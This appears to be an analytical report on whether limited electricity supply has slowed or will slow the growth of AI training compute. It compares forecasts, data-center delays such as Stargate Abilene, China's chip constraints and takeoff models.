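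Other forecasters checked whether there would be enough power and concluded that there probably would. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, projects a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, which would need about 10 GW. The compute is half the 2024 study's figure, but the report presents it as a continuation of the historical trend, so power did not cause the reduction. The report's discussion of compute finds "no impediment" from power before 2030. Its energy chapter is more cautious and says that runs beyond a few gigawatts may be impossible to organize by then. The chapter still expects the largest runs to reach several gigawatts, because developers can split them among sites and use solar panels, batteries or off-grid gas.

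In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) likewise expect that energy will not prevent growth in compute this decade, but they regard investment as a major source of uncertainty, since companies may stop spending if AI earns too little. The report includes a scenario from the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, in which AI progress slows by 2030. Energy is one of several causes, along with hardware, data and disappointed investors, and the scenario does not isolate its effect.

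Pilz and colleagues were more worried about power. They thought developers could probably get the chips and the money for the leading supercomputer of 2030, but that supplying its 9 GW of power would be the main obstacle. They suggested developers would respond by spreading training over several locations, and their projection for 2030 still extends the trend unchanged.

None of these forecasts lowers its main projection because of power. The table below shows how the projections would change if power were more limited than the forecasts assumed. Some of the tighter limits come from other studies, and the one for *AI in 2030* is a specific figure based on its own warning about a few gigawatts. The calculations hold efficiency fixed and use each forecast's own growth rate.

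| Forecast | Projected compute | Tighter power limit | Compute under that limit | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situational Awareness | 100 million H100-equivalents in 2030 | 8 GW instead of 100 GW | 8 million | 2.2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 | One 5 GW campus, 100-day run | 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 9 months |
| Dean | 83 million H100-equivalents in the US, end of 2027 | 20–30 GW instead of 50 GW | 33–50 million | 8–14 months |
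| Pilz and colleagues | 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 2030 | 5 GW instead of 9 GW | 1.1 × 10²² FLOP/s | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030 | 2–3 GW instead of 10 GW | 2–3 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 10–13 months |
| Bengio and colleagues | Run needing 4–16 GW in 2030 | 10 GW | At least 63% of the projection | Up to 4 months |

Most of the delays are around a year or less. Aschenbrenner's is longer because his cluster needs much more power than the others. Even under Epoch AI's supply estimate, his 2030 cluster would be nearly as large as the one he expected in 2028.

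Forecasts of supply have also risen since 2024. Epoch AI's 2024 study projected 30 GW for US AI data centers in 2030, and Epoch AI now thinks they may need that much by late 2027. Goldman Sachs expects demand from all US data centers to climb from 31 GW in 2025 to 66 GW in 2027. Growth of 15% a year from Epoch AI's starting point would give 61 GW of capacity in 2027. If developers can obtain this power, the 2024 ceiling was too low, and the actual limit was comfortably above the trend instead of slightly above it.

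The market-research firm Gartner is less optimistic. One of its analysts says in Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than conventional data center hardware* that AI capacity is "now constrained by power availability." Gartner still expects AI servers to use 84% more electricity in 2026 than in 2025, and another 47% in 2027. The slower growth in 2027 might reflect a shortage of power, but growth rates also tend to fall as an industry gets bigger.

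### From slower compute to slower progress

A delay in compute may delay AI's abilities by a different amount. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) tried to connect the two in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured ability by METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI system completes with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. The horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

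Their model has two parts. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so it grows with better algorithms as well as with more training compute. Algorithms improve in turn as researchers run experiments, which also take compute, although new ideas get harder to find. Once growth has settled down, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. A slowdown in compute then hits AI progress twice, through smaller training runs and through fewer experiments. Since the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates in the past, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that

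growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

Growth rates here are measured on a logarithmic scale, so slowing from fourfold to twofold growth a year halves the rate. The horizon would then double every 14 months instead of every seven. Slowing from fourfold to threefold growth would lengthen the doubling time to about nine months, and every later milestone would take 26% longer to reach.

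Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterward. In this projection, AI that can do one-month tasks with 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. The 2029 and 2033 dates are both based on the trend up to 2025, and the length of tasks AI can do has grown faster since, so the gap between the dates is more informative than either date.

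The slowdown in that example comes from money, but an electricity shortage that slowed compute equally would have the same effect in the model. The resulting delay is much longer than those in the table above because the slowdown is permanent. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether a power shortage would be temporary or would permanently reduce growth. The delay stays limited if developers take two or three years to get new turbine factories running and supply then grows as fast as before, but it keeps getting longer if power can never grow by more than 30% a year.

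The evidence for the model is limited. To test it, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where the algorithms stayed the same and only the compute changed. A single slope relating compute to time horizon accounted for 91% of the variation within the families, or 95% after they corrected for models that used compute inefficiently. The line flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive.

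The model also assumes that compute, not research labor, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that progress accelerates without more chips. If research labor matters too, and AI supplies more of it every year, better algorithms could make up for part of the missing compute. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up research in this way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, predicts that limits on compute will slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, with companies compensating in part by investing more in algorithms. It also predicts that AI will automate much of AI research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the remaining time to one-month tasks.

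## Whether power slowed AI compute from 2024 to 2026

For more than two years after the 2024 warnings about power, the largest AI data centers kept growing very quickly. Many projects opened late, but power was only one of the reasons.

### What developers built

xAI opened its first Colossus site in August 2024. From then until mid-2026, the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. The power of the largest site's computing equipment doubled every ten months. A doubling time converts into yearly growth as follows:

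yearly growth = 2^(12 ÷ doubling time in months)

Compute therefore grew about 3.3-fold a year and power about 2.3-fold, so each watt delivered about 43% more computing every year. This agrees with the gain of roughly 40% a year that Epoch AI reports for AI hardware, but the two figures are not independent, because for most sites Epoch AI calculates compute by multiplying its estimate of power by the efficiency of the chips the owner usually buys.

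The compute trend rests on only ten record-holding data points. To estimate the effect of errors in the data, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly changed the sites' sizes and opening dates. Nine in ten of the resulting growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year. That range is too wide to show whether growth had slowed from fourfold to threefold.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), as the largest site by both measures, with 1,246 MW of computing equipment and the computing capacity of 1.475 million H100s. Extending the trend line to that month gives about 1.4 million H100s, so the largest site was still on trend.

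Power at the largest sites also began to grow faster in the same years that developers began complaining about power. Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled about every 13 months between 2019 and early 2025, or grew 1.9-fold a year. The comparison with Epoch AI's figures is inexact, because Pilz and colleagues counted supercomputers and Epoch AI counts whole sites.

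World AI computing capacity grew at a similar rate. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research, puts growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The estimate of 30 GW for AI data centers at the end of 2025 comes from the same sales records. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover everything else in the building. The estimate is therefore the power that all the chips sold would need, including any still in a warehouse.

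Epoch AI's data on individual sites suggest a more recent world total of roughly 40 to 46 GW of facility power for AI. The 99 data centers it tracked in November 2026 had 15.7 GW of computing equipment and 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the September list had 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. The estimate assumes that the longer November list covers 44 to 50%, and is rough because the 44% is a share of compute, not power.

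Growth at the largest sites may soon pause. In June 2026 Epoch AI expected no data center to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the trend held, the largest data center would have the computing power of about 3.9 million H100s in October 2027. Epoch AI expected the largest at that point to be Google's Goodnight site, with the equivalent of 2 million, about one doubling or seven months behind the trend. It expected QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion, both due to finish around the end of 2027, to close the gap. But in October 2026 it cut its projection for Cedar Rapids from 3.7 million to 2.3 million, according to its *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI doesn't say whether power, chips or the owners' plans would cause the pause.

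### Which projects were late

Stargate is a $500 billion program by OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank. In April 2026 it had 0.3 GW running and more than 9 GW planned by 2029, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI first estimated that 0.6 GW was running, but halved its estimate after Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational at Abilene. Oracle's figure appears to exclude cooling and other overhead.

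| Stargate site | Planned facility power | Running in April 2026 | Expected completion | Main source of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 0.3 GW | Late 2026 | On-site gas and the grid |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | None | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | None | Late 2028 | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | None | Late 2028 | Mostly new plants and batteries built by the developer |
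| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | None | Late 2028 | 70% solar, wind and batteries |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | None | Late 2028 | The local utility |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Up to 0.3 GW | None | Unknown | Probably the grid |

Only about 3% of the planned capacity was running, but most of the sites were not due for another two and a half years. Abilene is the only site far enough along to compare with its schedule.

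In late 2025 The Information reported that Abilene should reach its full 1.2 GW by mid-2026. The site had 206 MW of computing equipment running at the start of 2026. It had 618 MW by September 10, when Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Based on the pace of earlier buildings, Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, bringing the total to 824 MW, or about 1.2 GW with cooling and other overhead. If that date is right, the site reached full power four or five months late.

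The first two buildings at Abilene went up in record time. Building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date for the third and fourth, but Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, reports in *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* that they were still not online in June. Epoch AI thinks they opened in late May. Cleanview also compares Abilene with Amazon's New Carlisle campus, where construction began at around the same time. New Carlisle, which gets its power from the grid, passed 1 GW in March 2026, well before Abilene with its on-site gas plant.

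A wider test compares the projections Epoch AI published in June 2026 with its estimates from late November. The table covers the six sites Epoch AI expected to be the largest by mid-November.

| Site | Projected in June (H100-equivalents) | Estimated in late November |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million by July 1 | 1.475 million |
| OpenAI's Abilene campus | 1.0 million by November 1 | 1.019 million |
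| Meta's Prometheus | 1.0 million by October 1 | 770,000 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 990,000 by November 15 | Less than 769,000 |
| New Carlisle | 820,000 by June 21 | 818,000, reached in October |
| Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta | 740,000 by June 14 | 769,000 |

Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites in November, so it must have been smaller than Fairwater Atlanta, the fifth largest. Together, the six sites had between 86% and 99% of the projected compute. Colossus 2 made up for most of the shortfall at the other sites. At 3.3-fold growth a year, a 14% shortfall is a delay of about six weeks.

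This comparison leaves out any delay that Epoch AI already knew about in June. Some of the differences may also come from new estimates of how many chips a site has rather than from construction. Epoch AI thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its figure for a record-holding site is off by more than a factor of 1.3.

Surveys of the whole industry show much more delay. The energy-data firm Currence tracked 777 planned data centers of more than 50 MW and expected 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 to be late, according to Patrizio (2026), *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026*. About 16 GW was due that year, but only about 5 GW of it was under construction by July, and building usually takes 12 to 18 months. By those numbers, more than two-thirds of the capacity would miss the year, so Currence's forecast looks optimistic. In 2025, more than a quarter of expected capacity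 missed its date, and developers quietly postponed another 10%.

Delays look worse in the surveys than at the six largest sites, partly because the surveys include many speculative projects. Developers have announced about 190 GW of projects since 2024, more than six times the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the end of 2025. AI developers lose no compute when a project that never had a customer misses its opening date.

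### What caused the delays

Mills (2026), in *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, reports that Goldman Sachs counted 86 data center projects that developers had canceled or significantly delayed between January and October 2026. The title quotes a Goldman banker, but the bank linked most of these cases, 76 of the 86, directly to local opposition rather than to power. The count gives small and large projects equal weight and leaves out the many projects that were only a few months late.

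*The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci, 2026) lists shortages of skilled labor and equipment, along with local opposition. Some of these obstacles overlap with power problems. For instance, a late transformer is an equipment problem that leaves a site without electricity. The table sorts some examples by whether a stronger grid would have helped.

| Cause | Example | Would a stronger grid have helped? |
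|---|---|---|
| Grid capacity | Texas could supply only eight buildings at Abilene until new lines were built | Yes |
| Power equipment | Transformers were so scarce that OpenAI almost considered assembling its own | Partly, since a site on the grid needs transformers too |
| On-site generation | New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to Stargate's Doña Ana site | Yes, if the site no longer needed the gas |
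| Labor | Developers could not find enough skilled construction workers | No |
| Finance | A tenant ended a $150 million deal to help fund a campus in West Texas | No |
| Local opposition | Voters rejected data center development in 40 of 41 ballot measures | Sometimes |

Problems with on-site power can continue after a site opens. Cleanview cites reporting by The Information that Abilene went offline for days at a time during its first winter because of faults in its power and cooling equipment. In New Jersey, officials have repeatedly refused an air permit for the 400 MW of ship engines meant to power a data center for Microsoft. Both developers generated their own power to avoid waiting for the grid, but a grid connection would have spared them these problems.

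Local opposition is the hardest cause of delay to classify. Some residents object to noise, water use or the buildings themselves, but many worry about their electricity bills. Cornell University researchers, in a study Arshad describes, estimated that data centers raised wholesale power prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and by almost 17% around Dallas. Across four grids, data centers paid only 38% of the infrastructure costs tied to their growth. If residents block a project because they expect higher bills, a shortage of cheap power has contributed to the delay, even if the developer never waited for a connection.

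A lack of money does not seem to have been a major cause of any slowdown so far. In August 2026 Epoch AI examined Anthropic's expansion and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. This could change, since the combined capital spending of five large cloud companies was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Goldman expects the largest cloud companies to borrow about 35% of what they invest in 2027.

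### The case that power was the main limit

Chips left idle for lack of power are the most direct evidence of a power shortage. In November 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that the company's biggest problem was power, not a glut of compute. According to TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory*, he spoke of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in" and said the supply of chips was not the issue. The statement reflects badly on Microsoft's own planning, which is some reason to believe it.

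Nadella did not say how many chips were idle or for how long. He also said he lacked "warm shells," meaning finished buildings with power and cooling ready for the chips. Delays by the utility or the builders can cause that shortage, and he mentioned both power and construction when he described the problem as finishing buildings fast enough close to power.

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls electricity the most binding constraint on US computing capacity and treats access to advanced chips as secondary. Its evidence includes waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market.

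CSIS also argues that the US grid has almost no spare capacity. The US added 172 GW of power plants, after retirements, between 2010 and 2025, but much of the new capacity is wind and solar, which grid planners can't fully count on at peak demand. The grid operator PJM counts 34% of onshore wind capacity and 13% of solar capacity as dependable, compared with 84% for coal. When CSIS applied these percentages to the whole country, it found that dependable capacity had not grown since 2010 and may have fallen. It concluded that each new gigawatt of data centers would need a new gigawatt of dependable power plants in the same region.

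A comparison by the insurance broker Howden is less convincing. Arshad reports that Howden found the power going to data centers has risen 19% a year since 2000, while grid capacity has grown 2% a year. But data centers used only about 5% of US grid capacity in 2025, and a small user can grow much faster than the grid for many years without running short. Most of the 25 years Howden covers also came before the AI boom.

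### The case that power added only months

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that power shortages would cause delays of months rather than years. The estimate relies partly on demand response, in which data centers cut their power use when demand peaks. A data center that did this would need fewer new power plants than CSIS assumes, but developers have so far used demand response only on a small scale.

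Epoch AI and CSIS both cite the gas turbines that xAI rented in Memphis. CSIS sees them as evidence of how badly developers need power, since xAI paid far more for electricity than a large grid-connected plant would have charged. Epoch AI sees them as proof that a developer willing to pay can get around a shortage. Both interpretations are reasonable, because power was scarce in Memphis but the scarcity delayed xAI very little.

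Events since then have mostly fit Epoch AI's estimate. Abilene was four or five months late, New Carlisle's latest expansion came about four months after the date projected in June, and the largest site was still on trend in November 2026. Developers of the largest AI sites avoided the seven-year waits in Northern Virginia by building in Texas, Indiana, Tennessee and other places where they could get power sooner.

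Developers may find this harder to repeat. An industry expert told The Information that about 4 GW of private power installations had begun in 2025, and that he knew of another 10 GW due to start in 2026. He also said makers of small gas turbines were almost sold out until 2028.

Epoch AI argues that companies have an incentive to complain about power and press for cheaper and faster electricity even if they could manage without it, because getting around a shortage costs money. OpenAI, for instance, urged the White House to have the country add 100 GW of generating capacity a year. That incentive is a reason to give less weight to executives' general complaints about power, but it doesn't explain why Microsoft would have bought chips that it couldn't plug in.

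### The case that chips were the tighter limit

Some people in the industry thought in early 2026 that chips were scarcer than power. TBPN Digest's *Chips or energy* (2026), a summary of a technology talk show, attributes this view to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and adds that energy would probably become the main limit by 2027. But it doesn't quote Altman or name the occasion, so it is weak evidence of what he said.

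The digest's argument for the claim is stronger than its sourcing. A company that needs power can choose among large gas plants, small turbines and diesel engines, which many factories already make. But one company, TSMC in Taiwan, has about 90% of the market for the most advanced chips. A new chip factory takes three to five years to reach volume production. It also needs dozens of lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and ASML produces about 50 a year.

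Altman and Nadella could both have been right. A company that ordered chips early and buildings late would be short of power, while another with finished buildings would be waiting for chips. The industry as a whole can be short of both if the buildings and the chips belong to different companies. Some of that mismatch disappears when one company gives up a site and another takes one over. In March 2026 OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene, and Microsoft later took over the adjacent 900 MW site.

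### China has the power but not the chips

China offers a partial test of what happens when electricity is plentiful. It added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024, compared with 51 GW in the United States, according to ruima's *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*. The investment bank Macquarie estimated that through 2030, AI in China would need only 1 to 5% as much power as the country had added in the previous five years, compared with 50 to 70% for the United States.

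Even so, Chinese AI data centers are much smaller. Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of computing equipment and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That was about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity when Epoch AI published its study of the site in early November, and it is now 5.5% because Colossus 2 has grown. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger than Horinger, but Epoch AI put it at only about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026.

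By the November figures, Colossus 2 has about 18 times as much compute as Horinger, because it has 7.3 times as much power and gets 2.5 times as much compute from each megawatt. That difference in efficiency is close to what ruima reports for individual systems, where Huawei's CloudMatrix uses 2.3 times as much energy per FLOP as Nvidia's GB200. If Huawei gave Horinger as much power as Colossus 2 and filled it with the same Huawei chips, Horinger would still have only about 40% as much compute.

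Huawei could build bigger sites to make up for this inefficiency, but it doesn't have enough chips to fill them. Its main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to hold a model's data. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will still have 11 times as much in 2028. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei would not reach half of Nvidia's output in 2027 even if it increased production a hundredfold.

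Construction at Horinger was not unusually fast either, despite plentiful electricity. The first building opened about 20 months after workers began clearing the land, compared with about 16 months at Abilene. Two sites are weak evidence, especially since Huawei may have been waiting for chips.

China's example therefore shows that plentiful power is not enough. It can't be used to estimate how much faster American developers would have grown with China's electricity supply, because that would require a country with both ample power and unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

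### Why fast growth doesn't settle the question

Measuring how much limited electricity slowed the growth of AI compute requires knowing how fast compute would have grown without that limit. Nobody can observe this, and compute could have grown quickly even if the limit slowed it a lot.

If a shortage of power made every large site open six months late, each new compute record would also come six months late. At 3.3-fold growth a year, the record at any given time would be 45% lower than without the shortage, but it would still double every seven months, because a constant delay does not change the growth rate.

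A lengthening delay reduces growth, but the slowdown can be hard to notice. If the delay rose from zero to six months over the two years from August 2024, developers needed 24 months to make 18 months' progress. Without the shortage, the record would then have grown 4.9-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold. Both rates fall within the range Epoch AI found in its simulations.

Announced plans are a poor guide to how much would have been built without power limits, because so many of the projects are speculative. Chip sales may understate it, because a company that expects to wait for power can order its chips later. After a year or two of such delayed orders, few companies would have idle chips even if power was still limiting them. Nadella's remark is valuable partly because it came before Microsoft had time to adjust its orders.

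Power limits can also raise costs rather than cause delays. A data center without its chips usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. The chief executive of Crusoe, which is building the Abilene data center, put that site's cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. If computing hardware costs another $30 billion per gigawatt, the total rises from about $40 billion to $49 billion, and a fixed budget buys 19% less compute. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, this sets a developer back about two months. The true loss is smaller, because a company that uses the grid also pays for power plants through its electricity bills.

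Removing one limit may also add little compute if the next limit is only slightly higher. If a company has power for 10 GW of computing and chips for 11 GW, unlimited electricity would give it only 10% more compute. Power would still be the binding constraint by the usual definition, and the company would be right to tell a reporter that power was holding it back. CSIS could therefore be right that power was the first limit, even if Epoch AI is right that it made little difference.

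### Data that would separate the two readings

A regular count of idle chips would be the most useful evidence of whether power slowed AI compute. By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips equal to about 20.2 million H100s. In March 2026, Epoch AI could find the equivalent of 5.2 million H100s operating at the sites it tracked. Most of the others were presumably running in data centers it hadn't found, but some may have been waiting for power. Microsoft and other large buyers know how many of their own chips are idle but do not publish the number.

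Construction records would also be useful if they gave three dates for each site: when the building was finished, when the chips arrived and when full power became available. Whichever came last set the opening date. Satellite images can show fairly well when the building was finished, but they rarely show the other two dates.

Prices could provide indirect evidence of whether power or chips are the main limit. If power is, rent for data centers with electricity should rise faster than the price of chips. If chips are scarcer, finished data centers should be standing empty while chip rental prices rise.

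A better test may come from Texas in spring 2027, when ERCOT may offer some Batch Zero developers less power than they requested and others the full amount. Researchers could then compare the two groups' compute over a few years. If the developers that got less power end up with much less compute, even after building their own plants or moving to other states, power was a serious limit. If they catch up within a few months, the shortage mostly raised their costs.

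## What the omission shows about how the models are built

Most forecasts made before 2024 had no variable for electricity, so they could not have predicted a power shortage under any settings. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) calculated the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software quality, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent. Cotra's forecast has the same basic form. This kind of equation relies on several assumptions about supply, some of which are much easier to correct than others.

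### The assumptions that hide electricity

In Davidson's equation, developers can buy any amount of compute at the going price, so doubling the budget doubles the compute. That is nearly true for a company renting a few thousand chips, but not for one that wants a large share of the chips the industry can make. A forecaster can fix most of this by adding a parameter that raises the price of compute when developers want a lot of it quickly. The fix is only approximate for power, because a site that has used up its grid connection may be unable to get more power for years at any price.

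FLOP per dollar also combines the costs of chips, buildings and electricity in one number. A forecaster can get the total cost right this way without knowing how many megawatts the chips need. Two chips with the same FLOP per dollar look identical, even if one draws twice as much power. The model lacks only a parameter for power per dollar of hardware. Colossus needed about 43 MW per billion dollars, and a figure like that is enough to turn a spending projection into a power projection.

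The assumption that supply responds at once is a flaw. In the equation, this year's compute depends on this year's spending, but a developer's power this year depends on turbines and transformers ordered years ago. Changing the price or efficiency of chips can't capture that delay. The model needs another variable that records past orders from year to year. Davidson acknowledged that the framework ignores lags in deploying AI and other delays.

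Finally, forecasters assumed that a growth trend would hold at any scale. It may not, because bigger purchases depend on slower parts of the supply chain, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*.

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Its own chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
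| A data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. Investors want to see what one round of spending earns before they pay for the next, so longer lead times slow spending too. Lengthening lead times would delay a trillion-dollar cluster for OpenAI from about 2030, the date on the old trend, to about 2035.

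A growth rate measured on small clusters contains no information about these later limits, so the assumption is flawed in principle. In practice, the largest AI site was still on trend in November 2026, even though such sites already cost tens of billions of dollars.

### A version of the equation with power in it

The smallest repair is to calculate how much compute the money allows, then how much the power allows, and take the lower figure:

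compute = min(spending × FLOP per dollar, power × FLOP/s per watt × time)

FLOP/s per watt here means the efficiency chips achieve in practice. Suppose a developer has $25 billion to spend on a year of computing and a site with 1 GW of power. At Cotra's 2025 price of 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the money would buy 10²⁸ FLOP. But a gigawatt of H100s running at 40% of peak speed performs only about 7.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, so about a quarter of the budget can't buy any computing until the site gets more power.

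The power in the equation is whatever suppliers decided to build some years earlier. Suppose they look at current demand, assume that it will grow 1.5-fold a year, and order enough equipment to meet it. That would be an ambitious plan for an energy company: Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* gives 1.5-fold as the peak yearly growth of solar capacity, between 2001 and 2010. Now suppose that demand really grows 2.3-fold a year, the rate at which the record for power at a single AI site has grown since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI. By the time the equipment arrives, demand exceeds supply by a factor of

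shortfall = (2.3 ÷ 1.5)^(lead time in years)

| Lead time | Power wanted ÷ power supplied | Resulting delay in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 4 months |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 9 months |
| 3 years | 3.6 | 13 months |
| 4 years | 5.5 | 17 months |

The delays assume that compute grows 3.3-fold a year, as it has at the largest sites.

In this example the shortfall stays the same share of demand. Suppliers start each plan from the latest demand, including the demand they are failing to meet, so supply also grows 2.3-fold a year, from a lower level. If they planned only from the electricity they were delivering, supply would grow 1.5-fold a year and the shortfall would keep widening. Requests for grid connections are therefore useful to planners even when many are speculative, but they are a poor substitute for a forecast. In *AI data center energy in 2026*, Mytton (2026) describes EPRI's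 latest estimates, which start from existing and announced projects, as more a measure of claims on future power than a forecast.

The example also leaves out most of what developers do about a shortage, such as renting turbines, outbidding other customers and choosing chips that do more computation per watt. A leading developer can also take compute from the rest of the industry, since most AI compute probably belongs to other users, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The example has no spare capacity at the start, and its suppliers never learn that they are underestimating growth. While these simplifications make the shortage look larger, the 2.3-fold growth rate could make it look smaller, because it is the growth that developers achieved and they may have wanted more.

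Inputs other than power also have lead times, so a fuller version would have more terms inside the minimum. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of gas turbines, transformers, advanced chips and other computing parts tightened over the past year.

Nothing at the largest sites so far resembles a 5.5-fold shortfall. Abilene's four- or five-month delay would fit a lead time of about one year, although its schedule may already have allowed for some of the wait. Lead times also depend on politics. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* argues that even with power constraints, a US national project could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, a size that Epoch AI's 2024 study expected in 2030. Forecasters should therefore try a range of lead times, including some much shorter than the industry now reports.

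### Takeoff on chips that already have power

A constant shortfall delays the start and end of a takeoff equally, so AI arrives later but the takeoff lasts just as long. The takeoff gets longer if the shortfall grows during the takeoff. This could easily happen, because very capable AI would be profitable, so developers would want to add compute even faster than before.

Suppose demand growth jumps from 2.3-fold to 4-fold a year when the takeoff begins, and the lead time is two years. Suppliers have already placed the orders that determine how much power will be available in those two years, so power grows 5.3-fold while demand grows 16-fold. The shortfall widens from 2.4-fold to 7.1-fold.

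Developers can still make a lot of progress without new power plants. They can improve their software to get more out of the chips they have, move chips from other work to the largest training run, or replace old chips with ones that do more computing per watt.

Davidson's numbers give a rough idea of how far this could go. In Davidson's simulations, where the median takeoff lasted about three years, the median increase in effective compute was about 2,000-fold. Suppose power grows only 1.5-fold a year in that time and chips become 40% more efficient each year:

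- Physical compute grows about ninefold in three years, if developers replace all their old chips.
- The largest training run grows another tenfold if its share of the world's AI compute rises from 2.5%, Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, to 25%.
- Software has to supply the remaining factor of about 22, or 2.8-fold a year.

Davidson wrote that software was already improving about twofold a year, so 2.8-fold would be a modest acceleration as AI does more and more of the research. The calculation makes optimistic assumptions about hardware, since no developer replaces every chip at once and few could gather a quarter of the world's compute for one run. If the run's share of the world's compute stayed at 2.5%, software would have to improve about sixfold a year.

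It is uncertain whether software progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduces the AI Futures Project's current model, focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In 38% of its simulations, better taste alone would make each doubling of AI's boost to research come faster than the last, with no extra compute. A power shortage would do little to slow such a takeoff. With median settings, each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before if only taste improved, so the pace would depend more on new chips and the power to run them. In the model by Whitfill and colleagues, software progress cannot keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, so a lasting power shortage slows it too.

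### Growth that needs more power plants

Power matters much more if growth depends on building ever more chips, robots, factories and power plants. In a 2026 series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested all its output. Binder assumes that free robots and AI replace every worker, and uses US government data on what 398 industries buy from one another.

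Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares sectors by payback time, which is how long a sector's equipment must run to produce enough output to replace itself, counting everything its suppliers need. No economy can keep growing faster than its slowest sector can replace its equipment.

| Sector | Payback with current technology | Payback if everything runs on solar power |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
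| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Compute | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Doubling time of the whole economy* | *7 months* | *17 months* |

Energy production limits growth the most in both cases. With current technology the margin is small, since electric power takes only a day longer than machine tools. Making energy free would shorten the economy's doubling time only from about seven months to five and a half, because other sectors would then limit growth. In the solar economy, electric power is by far the slowest sector, and its payback time alone would prevent the economy from doubling in less than 13 months. Binder also cites studies that add up the energy needed to build each kind of power source. They put the payback at around one year, closer to the solar figure in the table than to 30 or 41 days.

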